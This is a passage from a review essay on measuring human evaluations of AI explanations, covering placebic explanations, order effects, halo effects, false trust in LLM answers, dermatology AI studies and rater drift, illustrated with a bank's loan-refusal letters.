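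*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that adding explanations, some of which were random, never raised people's stated trust in a text classifier and lowered their trust in the most accurate one. Readers have a better chance of noticing a problem with random highlights, which are wrong, than with empty explanations. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the mere presence of explanatory text raised confidence, but the readers in that study were language models.

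Using a placebic explanation, one that looks like a reason but gives no information, as the baseline controls for the credit raters give to any explanation. If the bank's new letter scores 3.8 and the old system sent no reasons, the bank can't tell how much of the score comes from having any letter at all. A letter giving only the reason "our assessment did not meet the requirements for this loan" might score 3.3, which would leave 0.5 for the content. This works only if the empty letter looks like a real explanation. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a chess study, used "This move is the most advantageous" as the empty counterpart to a message about forking the king and rook with a pawn.

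Two studies have tested placebic explanations, one on lay people and one on people with IT backgrounds. Eiband and colleagues' results give no reason to expect technical training to stop people from being swayed by such explanations. Neither study tested specialists in the subject of the explanation.

### First impressions

Seeing a system fail early may lead people to distrust it later, while early successes can make them careless. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) asked 110 students to check whether the staff in a set of cooking videos followed kitchen rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students could search the videos with an AI system. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. About half the students started with the first four rules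 and the rest with the other four.

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied on it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. Order accounted for about 6% of the variance in each case. Showing some students explanations of the system's answers did not remove the effect. Students who saw weaknesses first also reported using the explanations less. Nourani and colleagues say in their discussion that these students found the explanations less helpful, but their reported results establish only the difference in use.

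Newer and larger experiments found much smaller effects. In the first of two experiments in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026), 359 people looked at 40 blurred photographs. A box on each showed where a fictitious classifier had supposedly found a face, and participants had six seconds to accept the box or move it. Overall, 60% of the boxes each person saw were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, for another it stayed constant, and for the third it fell from 80% to 40%. Afterwards, the groups' average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical, at 3.06, 3.11 and 3.13 out of 7.

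The order of the errors had only a slight effect on behaviour. When the model's box was wrong and the photograph was difficult, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the model a little less. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. Nourani and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The effect may have been smaller here because participants could often see the face for themselves, whereas Nourani's students had to decide which videos to inspect. Both studies asked for opinions only at the end, so they don't show how a panel's score for one letter depends on the letter before it.

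Expertise can make first impressions matter more. Nourani and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which a bad first impression significantly lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. Experts can recognise an early error, and may draw a firmer conclusion from it than novices would.

The usual control is to randomize the order of the letters, but the bank has to draw a new order for each rater. If every rater got the same shuffled sequence, the first letter would keep any advantage of its position across the whole panel.

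### One impression behind several scores

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* attributed its overlapping scores to a halo effect, but the overall impression behind a halo effect may come from something other than the explanation. In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people who made larger errors on the test rated the explanations as less helpful (r = −0.32). Performance accounted for about 10% of the variance in those ratings, while whether the explanations had any content made a difference of only 2%. Participants saw their bonus payment after each test answer and filled in the questionnaire last, so some ratings may have reflected winnings rather than the explanations. But part of the correlation could be legitimate, since people who got more help from an explanation should do better and rate it higher. Asking for ratings before participants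 learn their results would help to separate the influence of winnings from that of the help they received.

The jargon experiments show that a halo effect isn't inevitable. When the same people rated the same texts, the same-length jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.40 and lowered their comprehensibility by 0.48. A single overall impression would have moved both ratings in the same direction. The AI experts in Feustel and colleagues' study also judged qualities separately, preferring the language model's answers in general but marking them down for correctness. However, they had the source material in front of them, so this doesn't show that experts avoid halo effects without it.

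To reduce the effect, the bank could ask for one quality at a time. Raters would score all the letters for clarity, then score them all for usefulness in a new order. They would no longer have a letter's clarity score in view or fresh in mind when they judged its usefulness.

### Length and a confident tone

A longer explanation may look more thorough, but it usually also contains more, so a simple comparison of long and short explanations is weak evidence of bias. The jargon experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo offer a partial test. For complete explanations, adding jargon increased the length from roughly 40 words to 60 without raising satisfaction. For circular ones, jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 when it made the text longer and by 0.40 when it didn't. The 0.28 difference may be due to length, but the longer version also kept plain wording that the shorter one had lost, and readers found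 it easier to comprehend. These results from lay people suggest that extra words are most likely to raise satisfaction when they can hide a gap in the explanation.

Differences in length also complicate the studies of placebic explanations. In one of Shymanski and colleagues' examples, about a couple with short lifespans, the empty explanation has 33 words and the useful one has 19. If readers give credit for length, the extra length could have helped the empty explanation.

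There is less evidence about tone. In the nutrition study by Eiband and colleagues, the four people who chose the salad after reading real explanations said they followed the recommendation because the system was highly certain. Four people in the placebic group also chose it. Their app displayed no certainty, but it stated confidently that the recommendation would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The effect of confidence can't be isolated from these results because the explanations also differed in content. Lukassen and colleagues cite other work on how the fluency and framing of language models' explanations sustain trust in wrong answers.

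A direct test would keep the letter's reasons the same and change only how firmly they are worded. One version might read "Your income was the main reason", and another "Your income was probably the main reason". The bank should then check which wording the evidence supports, because the cautious one isn't necessarily more accurate. If income made by far the largest contribution, "probably" would understate what the bank knows.

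Visible sources can also signal authority. In the study by Łajewska and Balog, naming the source of an answer raised trust more than any other type of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Trust did not always follow the quality of the answers. Raters may be right to value a source they can check, so the control is to vary whether the source supports the answer.

### Comparing the controls

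Some controls reduce a bias, while others measure how much of a score it could account for.

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for each rater | Spreads any advantage of coming first across all versions | What readers learn from one version and use on the next |
| One quality per pass | Makes it harder to carry a score from one quality to another | An impression strong enough to form again on every reading |
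| Matched length | Removes credit for extra words | Jargon, tone and layout |
| Empty explanations | Show how high a score can get without content | Which feature of the text earned the score |
| Wrong explanations | Show whether raters notice errors | Errors that raters have no means of checking |

There is little reason not to randomize the order in which raters read the two versions, but reading the first can still affect how they rate the second. Suppose the letter with "debt-to-income ratio" scores 3.1 when people read it first and 3.6 when they read it after the plain version, which taught them what the phrase means. The plain version scores 3.8 in either position. Its lead is 0.45 averaged over both orders, but 0.7 when only first letters are counted. Applicants receive only one letter, so the bank should use each rater's score for the first letter, even though this leaves it with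 half the scores.

Rating two qualities in separate passes takes longer because each person has to read every letter twice, and familiarity could raise the clarity scores on the second reading. None of the experiments above tested whether separate passes work better than asking everything at once. The bank could instead have different people rate each quality. That prevents a person's answer on clarity from influencing their answer on usefulness, but if everyone is impressed by polished writing, both groups will still favour the polished letter.

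Matching letters for length can easily remove some of the quality that raters are supposed to judge. This happens if one letter is longer because it mentions an additional factor in the refusal, and that factor is cut to save words. Cruz and Lombrozo replaced words instead of deleting content, and the bank could also preserve content by trimming greetings and repetition first.

Empty and wrong explanations are the most informative addition, if the raters could in principle tell them apart from good ones. The false sentence about the credit cards would test only raters who have the SHAP list. For lay raters, the bank could plant a contradiction visible in the letter itself, such as a refusal that cites an unusually high income as a risk. The bank should use the same number of bad letters in each session, because good letters may score higher when they appear beside terrible ones.

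Researchers often exclude participants who miss a planted error, assuming they weren't paying attention. In studies of explanations, this can remove the people whose reactions matter most. If a third of lay raters accept the contradictory letter, some real applicants probably would too, and a panel without those raters would make the bank's letters look safer than they are.

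## Whether high ratings go with understanding and warranted trust

A loan applicant can rate the bank's letter as very clear and still be wrong about what would have got her the loan. Researchers test whether good ratings are deserved by giving people a task with a right answer, such as predicting the model's next decision or spotting its mistakes, and comparing their results with their ratings of the explanation.

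### Marking what people do

In a prediction test, people study explanations of some of a model's outputs and then predict what it will do with new cases. The bank could show the applicant five letters explaining refusals, then give her twenty new applications and ask which the model would refuse. If the model refuses 14 of the 20, someone who answers "refused" every time scores 70% without understanding anything. The bank therefore needs a comparison group that sees the five decisions without the letters, and it should score the refused and accepted applications separately.

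A good score shows that she knows how the model behaves. It doesn't show that a loan officer with the same knowledge would overrule the model when it is wrong. To test that, the bank could have officers review 100 old loans with the model's recommendation for each. (They have to be loans that it actually made, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.) Suppose the model is right about 80 of them:

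| Officer | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Decision accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 20% |
| Reads the current explanations | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% | 14% |
| Reads better explanations | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86% | 8% |

Decision accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right. The first two officers have the same accuracy, although one of them never opened a file. The second officer caught eight of the model's mistakes but also overruled it eight times when it was right.

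False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If *p* is the share of outputs that are right, *r* the acceptance rate for right outputs and *w* the acceptance rate for wrong ones, then

false trust = (1 − p)w / (pr + (1 − p)w)

The second officer's false trust is (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.12/0.84, or 14%. If the model were right half the time and the officer's habits stayed the same, his false trust would be 40%. Studies with different model error rates therefore can't be compared on false trust. The measure is also undefined for someone who rejects everything, because there are no accepted answers to divide by.

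Using the two acceptance rates avoids both problems. The gap between them, 90 − 60 = 30 points for the second officer, measures how well he tells right recommendations from wrong ones. An explanation that raises both rates by the same amount increases his trust without improving his ability to tell them apart.

### Exam problems with an unreliable AI

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured both acceptance rates for several kinds of explanation. They recruited high school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each problem came with an answer from the language model DeepSeek R1, and four of the eight answers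 were wrong. Participants said whether they thought each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a one-sided explanation, generated by another language model to support the answer. A third saw the reasoning trace, the long working text that R1 produced before answering, and a fourth saw a summary of it. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not be.

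| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

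Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports only part of this. False trust was highest in the group that got no explanation, so by the paper's own measure every kind of explanation helped. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subject, but the other groups came from the same population and differed in having received an explanation.

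The trace did better than the conclusion suggests. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates was 21 points with either the trace or the two-sided explanation, compared with 6 for the answer alone. On problems that participants said they could not solve, they judged the answer correctly 59% of the time with the trace and 57% with the two-sided explanation.

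The one-sided explanation fits the description better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the increase from 54.2% to 58.0% is about four answers, and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap almost entirely. The evidence is stronger that people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and that the two-sided group judged answers more accurately than the group without explanations (p = 0.032). These are the only significant results among twelve comparisons of what people did. If none of the differences were real, twelve independent tests would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time.

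The differences would also be smaller in most uses, because this AI was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people's rates of accepting right and wrong answers did not change, false trust would be about 9% with no explanation, 8% with a one-sided explanation and 7% with a two-sided one.

### Which explanations people called helpful

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes most often for one-sided explanations, at 83%. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written those explanations from only the problem and R1's answer, so they couldn't have taught people how R1 reached it. People gave the lowest ratings to the trace, which did come from R1, though it may not have described the model's computations accurately.

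The published percentages can be converted back into counts, which show how often people accepted answers after calling the explanation helpful:

| Explanation | Called helpful: right accepted | Called helpful: wrong accepted | Not helpful: right accepted | Not helpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 66 of 84 | 49 of 82 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 18 |
| Summary | 55 of 66 | 44 of 62 | 11 of 34 | 7 of 38 |
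| Trace | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |
| Two-sided | 53 of 73 | 30 of 66 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 30 |

People called one-sided explanations helpful almost as often for wrong answers (82 of 100) as for right ones (84 of 100). An explanation of a wrong answer could be helpful if it let people see the mistake, but people accepted 49 of the 82 wrong answers whose explanations they had called helpful.

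When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When they said the trace had not helped, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. Nearly all of the benefit of traces therefore came from those that people rated unhelpful. Perhaps the traces behind wrong answers were more often muddled, which gave readers who disliked them good reason to doubt the answer. A developer who kept only the traces rated helpful would discard the ones that led people to doubt wrong answers.

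With two-sided explanations, by contrast, people distinguished right from wrong answers better when they called the explanation helpful (73% against 45%) than when they didn't (52% against 50%).

These subgroups are small, and nobody planned the comparison in advance. Participants also judged the answer before rating the explanation, so rejecting an answer may have led them to rate the explanation as unhelpful, rather than the other way round. Either way, "helpful" ratings went with good judgment for one kind of text and poor judgment for another.

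### Arguments for and against

Participants who saw two-sided explanations accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as participants who saw only the answer, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Two-sided explanations therefore don't work just by making people suspicious. However, acceptance of right answers was six points lower with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones.

An example in the paper helps explain that drawback. R1 had solved an integral correctly, but the model writing the two-sided explanation still had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. It wrote that someone could misapply a symmetry rule or make a sign error, but it didn't identify any such mistake in the solution. A reader who can't check the integral may mistake these possible errors for evidence of an actual one.

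Si, Goyal and colleagues had tried the same remedy in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024), which Palod and colleagues cite as a model for theirs. Crowd workers checked factual claims using either a language model's explanations or passages from a search engine. They were about equally accurate with both and faster with the explanations, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but it did not make people significantly more accurate than the search passages did. The passages also let people look at evidence the model had not written.

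In the bank's case, the applicant's file is the equivalent of the search passages. A loan officer could read one paragraph arguing for the refusal and another arguing against it, but he may do as well by opening the file and checking whether the income is right.

### Skin diagnosis by lay people and physicians

The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports larger experiments on medical images with both lay people and experts. The experiments separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

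In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether they showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI classifier was right about ten of the 12. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image areas that had influenced it, or similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons. The language model GPT-4V wrote the reasons to fit whatever the classifier had predicted, right or wrong. Participants' accuracy changed as follows once they had the AI's help:

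| Shown with the image | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong, as expected if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. The language model's reasons had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, neither the extra gain when the AI was right (p = 0.18) nor the extra loss when it was wrong (p = 0.11) was significant separately. The difference between them, which is the result relevant to reliance, was significant (p = 0.032).

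The extra reliance is worth having only if the AI is right often enough. The language model's reasons added 4.8 points to the gain when the AI was right and 6.5 points to the loss when it was wrong, so they are better than the prediction alone if the AI is right more than 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5), or about 58%, of the time. In this experiment the AI was right 83% of the time, and lay people did best overall with the explanation that misled them most. With an AI as unreliable as the one in the exam study, they would have done worst with that explanation. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far more serious than worrying about a harmless mole.

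The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph without a list to choose from. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy changed by about two points at most, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and suggest that physicians check an explanation against what they already know. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, quotes him as saying that for less experienced users, by contrast, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

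That may be right, but the physicians' accuracy could not have fallen much, because without help their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces his own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to it completely, yet his accuracy doesn't change. Measuring deference would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's specific mistake.

Xu and colleagues compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. The share of "deferential" people was about seven percentage points higher among the students, after adjustment for other differences. But the study counted participants as deferential if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, which includes anyone who ignored the AI and didn't recognise the disease. Physicians probably recognise more diseases than students do, so some of the gap may reflect differences in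 knowledge rather than in deference.

The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis and the language model's reasons before making their own diagnosis than when they made their own first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, so the reason to have people judge first is more to keep them independent than to improve results.

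### What lay people found convincing

In the preprint, three dermatologists scored every explanation for correctness and informativeness, and Xu and colleagues divided the explanations into high and low quality. When the AI was right but the explanation was of low quality, lay people's accuracy rose by about ten points more with the language model's reasons than with heat maps or similar images. Xu and colleagues describe this as misplaced trust in poor explanations. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, goes further than the preprint supports in reporting that the lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

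But the study inferred trust from changes in diagnosis, in cases where following the AI was correct. A poor heat map may put people off by highlighting the wrong patch of skin, whereas a poor list of reasons still looks like a list of reasons. When the AI was wrong, the language model's low-quality reasons did not mislead people significantly more than the low-quality alternatives, but its high-quality reasons misled them more than high-quality heat maps did (p = 0.033). This suggests that the explanations to worry about are those that dermatologists considered sound but that supported a wrong diagnosis.

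Participants in the experiment also rated their trust in the AI and rated its explanations on four statements, for example that the explanations helped in making the final decision. Physicians who rated the explanations higher were not significantly more accurate (p = 0.27), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful relationship. Lay people who reported more trust in the AI were slightly more accurate on average, but their accuracy did not rise more than that of less trusting lay people after they saw its output.

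### Trust that barely falls

Warranted trust should be lower when the system is wrong, at least among people who can see the mistake. Aziz (2026) tested this on hate speech detection in the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*. Eight participants read 100 posts, each with a classifier's verdict, and rated four versions of the output for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. One version gave the verdict alone. The other three contained explanations that a GPT model wrote without the verdict, with the verdict, or with both the verdict and SHAP scores for individual words.

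Participants trusted all three kinds of explanation more than the bare verdict. When the verdict was wrong, their average trust was still 96% to 98% of what it was when the verdict was right, which is the difference between 4.0 and about 3.9 on a five-point scale. Unlike the people judging exam problems, these participants could read the post and form their own opinion. People often differ about what counts as hate speech, so some participants may have disagreed with the official label and thought a "wrong" verdict was right. Each person also gave 1,200 ratings, so fatigue may have affected their answers.

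Aziz also reports that participants' ratings of faithfulness had almost no correlation with true faithfulness (below 0.03). But the study measured true faithfulness by agreement with HateXplain, a collection of posts in which human annotators had marked the words that justified their labels. Such agreement shows whether an explanation gives the reasons a person would give, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, because the classifier may have relied on entirely different words. The result is still a problem for anyone who uses such ratings, because they were almost unrelated to whether an explanation cited the words that other people found decisive. Adding SHAP scores raised the faithfulness ratings by 0.17 points but did not help participants recognise which explanations matched the marked words.

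The ratings in *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) are harder to relate to performance. 406 crowd workers and journalists judged news articles using an AI system's truthfulness score. One group saw only the score. A second group also saw a readability grade and highlights on emotional language and on claims worth checking. A third saw a written reason for the score. People rather than a language model wrote these reasons, to simulate what an ideal system might produce.

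Both additions significantly raised ratings of usefulness and understandability. Their effect on accuracy is less clear. With written reasons, median accuracy was higher for both journalists and crowd workers, but individual results were also more spread out, and the paper reports no significance test for either difference. Its abstract states that explanations did not consistently improve performance, while its results section attributes higher performance to them. Even a reliable gain in overall accuracy would not show whether people had become better at catching the system's errors or had just agreed with it more often. Distinguishing the two would have required separate rates for how often people accepted the system's answers when it was right and when it was wrong.

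### Where explanations did help

The evidence is mixed. The highlights that González and colleagues tested made even their absurd model much easier for workers to predict. The workers could not have predicted that model by guessing sensible answers, so they must have learned from the highlights how it behaved.

Experts have benefited too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their scores on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions to 82.7% when they also saw its explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 did better, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. The gain is small, but it is in addition to any benefit from the predictions themselves. It doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes.

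*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite it as an example of explanations making no significant difference to diagnostic performance. A hospital that had seen only the trust ratings could not have known whether the explanations improved diagnosis.

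Explanations can also improve calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Among Xu and colleagues' physicians, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated without AI (r = 0.08). With the language model's reasons, the correlation was 0.49, so more confident physicians tended to be right more often. Judging from the reported p-value, that correlation is based on only about 26 physicians. For lay people, the same kind of explanation made calibration worse when the AI was wrong.

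Other information may protect people from wrong answers better than explanations do. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Showing sources or leaving inconsistencies visible in the text reduced reliance on wrong answers.

### What a rating can stand for

A rating of understandability is direct evidence only of whether readers feel able to follow the text. The bank has reason to care about that even if nothing else improves, since an applicant who feels lost may not contest a wrong refusal. A low score is also worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is useless. The exam participants, for example, liked reasoning traces least but judged answers as well with them as with anything else.

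If the bank wants to use ratings as a measure of understanding, it has to show that the two are related for its own letters and readers. It could randomly assign eight versions of a letter among 200 applicants and ask each applicant to rate the letter and then take a prediction test. The results could show two different correlations. Applicants who give higher ratings may score better on the test, much as in Nicolson and colleagues' study of clinicians. But this could happen because people who are good with numbers both like the letters and do well on tests, in which case the correlation wouldn't help the bank choose a letter. To choose by ratings, the bank needs the versions with higher average ratings to also have higher average test scores. Eight versions are few for estimating that second correlation, but they could reveal a version with high ratings and low test scores.

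The test also has to fit the decision. Judging whether an answer is correct, as Feustel and colleagues' experts did, is a different task from predicting what the loan model will do next. Some researchers give usefulness tests to language models instead of people, and those results need a separate comparison with results from human readers.

Trust ratings need to cover cases where the system is wrong as well as cases where it is right. Suppose loan officers give one style of explanation an average trust rating of 4.2 when the model is right and 4.1 when it is wrong, and give another style 3.8 and 2.4. If the model is right 80% of the time, the first style averages about 4.2 overall and the second about 3.5, so a bank choosing by average rating would keep the first. But only the second style gives officers a reason to check the file when the model is wrong.

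## How repeated rounds change the raters

If the bank sent both versions of its letter to the same ten people, they already knew roughly how it words a refusal when they read the second, and those who had asked about the debt-to-income ratio may have looked it up. Drift is a change over time in how a person scores the same material. To observe it, researchers have to keep the system constant while people go through several rounds. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments that did this.

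### Three rounds with a system that never improved

In the first experiment, 107 crowd workers checked whether boxes presented as the work of software correctly marked the human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, and the boxes were right in about 24 of the 30 photographs in each of the three rounds. Some participants only said whether each result was right or wrong, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their answers, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. They told the rest that the answers were for quality control. After each round, everyone estimated how accurate the software had been. The estimates fell between the first round and the third, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly between groups.

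In the second experiment, a simple text classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. In each of three rounds, 144 crowd workers read 15 passages, rated the relevance of the listed words from 1 to 5, and then estimated the classifier's accuracy, which was always 80%. One group gave no feedback to the system, another corrected its classifications, and a third also chose better words. This time the estimates rose in every round, even among people who gave no feedback.

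Everyone had read the passages in the same order, so the classifier might have looked better only because of which passages came later. In the third experiment, Honeycutt and colleagues therefore varied the order of the three sets of passages among 94 computer science students, using every possible order. Perceived accuracy rose again, and so did the rated relevance of the words.

| Experiment | Perceived accuracy from round 1 to round 3 | Variance due to round | Rated relevance of the explanations |
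|---|---|---|---|
| Face boxes, 107 crowd workers | Fell | 2% | Not asked |
| Topic words in a fixed order, 144 crowd workers | Rose | 17% | No two rounds differed significantly |
| Topic words in varied orders, 94 students | Rose | 5% | Rose |

The relevance ratings in the third experiment are the best evidence of drift in ratings of explanations. The order of the word lists varied between students, so the lists shown in the third round were, taken together, practically the same as those shown in the first. The higher ratings must therefore have come from changes in the raters, not from better lists. The round accounted for about 6% of the variance in relevance ratings. It accounted for much less of the variance in perceived accuracy than it had in the second experiment. This suggests that the fixed order in the second experiment produced part of the rise seen there, although the two experiments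 also had different participants.

A good retest correlation does not rule out this kind of drift. The XEQ scale's correlation of 0.76 would have been the same if everyone had scored five points higher the second time.

### Where the evidence for lower trust comes from

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, giving feedback lowered people's trust when there was an objectively correct answer. The first experiment does not support this. People who corrected boxes did not report significantly lower trust than people who only answered right or wrong. Their estimates of accuracy were lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance (the paper gives p = 0.050, but its reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.057). They did give significantly more negative answers when asked at the end how the system had changed.

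The claim about trust depends on an earlier experiment by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*. It used the same photographs, with 153 crowd workers. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for one group, fell from 90% to 70% for another and stayed at 80% for a third. In all three groups, people who corrected boxes reported lower trust and lower accuracy than people who did not. But only those who corrected boxes had heard that the system was learning, so their lower ratings could have come from making the corrections or from disappointment that a system supposedly learning from them still made mistakes.

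The 2026 experiment added the two missing groups: people who corrected boxes without hearing that the system was learning, and people who heard this but made no corrections. Hearing it made no detectable difference, which suggests the corrections were the cause. But the message may not have been very convincing. When Honeycutt and colleagues asked the people who had heard it whether the system used their feedback correctly, the average answer was 4.71 out of 7, not far above the midpoint.

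The newer experiment reuses the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is also not an independent confirmation. It cannot show whether corrections do more harm when people believe the system is learning, because that test compares the two 2020 groups with the two newer ones. Any difference could be due to when the researchers collected the data.

People in the 2020 experiment noticed real changes in accuracy, and those who saw the software improve said so. Yet Honeycutt and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between them and the people who saw it get worse. Both groups had seen 18 errors in 90 photographs by the time they answered the trust questions, and perhaps the total mattered more to them than the direction of change. If the bank asks about trust only after the last round, it could miss an improvement that its raters have noticed. Participants in all these experiments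 were asked about trust only once, at the end, so none of the experiments shows whether trust rose or fell from round to round.

### Why the scores moved in opposite directions

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors become more memorable when people have to correct them. Redrawing a box takes more effort than agreeing with the software, so people may remember the failures better than the successes. This could explain why people who corrected boxes were more negative than people who didn't, but not why estimates also fell among people who only clicked "right" or "wrong". For that group, the researchers propose that obvious mistakes, which couldn't be excused as a matter of opinion, gradually undermined confidence.

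The researchers propose that raters in the text experiments adapted to the system's reasoning. There is no single correct list of the five most telling words in a passage, so someone who would have chosen differently can come to accept the classifier's choice. Similarly, a loan officer might object in the first week that the model gives too much weight to the length of the loan, but after two hundred letters see it as a normal reason to refuse someone.

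But other kinds of drift would also raise the scores. Participants may have needed a round to learn how to read the word lists, or they may have become tired and started approving everything. Honeycutt and colleagues deliberately corrupted the classifier so that it treated "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of a history book, which could help separate these explanations. Raters who had only learned to read the lists should still reject "hardware" as evidence of history. If ratings of the lists with these misleading words rose as much as ratings of the other lists, adaptation or inattention would be more likely.

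The paper concludes more broadly that feedback does harm when it is objective but not when it is a matter of opinion. But the second group in the text experiments corrected the classifier's decisions, which were objectively right or wrong, and their opinion of it rose like everyone else's. They also rated the word lists, but correcting objective mistakes is evidently not enough to lower people's estimates. The two tasks differed in other ways. One used pictures and the other text, one had no explanations, and mistakes were probably easier to see in the photographs. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly.

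Everyone in these experiments had to give feedback, and the system never used it. Sessions averaged only about 11 to 24 minutes. A panel that comments on a letter and sees the new wording a month later may change in other ways, and its members have more time to forget what they wrote.

### Expectations before the first round

Raters have opinions about machine explanations before they read any, and those opinions can change as they read. In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would consider a system that explained its classifications in words, compared with one that gave only the classification. The participants then had an hour to judge several language models' explanations of why posts were or were not abusive. When asked the same two questions again, they gave ratings that were 47.78% lower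 for usefulness and 64.32% lower for trustworthiness.

The direction is clear, but the percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on how the scale is numbered. A move from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a fall of 50%, but if the same five responses were numbered from 0 to 4, the move would be from 3 to 1, a fall of 67%. Also, no comparison group answered twice without reading explanations in between. The language models were small, and much better ones have since replaced them.

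The participants first rated explanations they had imagined and then rated real ones, so the fall isn't drift in the strict sense. But raters on a panel could adjust their expectations in the same way while scoring. Suppose the bank's raters expect an AI company's best work and mark the first letter down because it disappoints them. By the second round they know what to expect, and an equally good letter might score higher. None of these studies tested this, but the bank can easily take the precaution of having raters score two or three practice letters first and discarding those scores.

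### When the raters and the material change together

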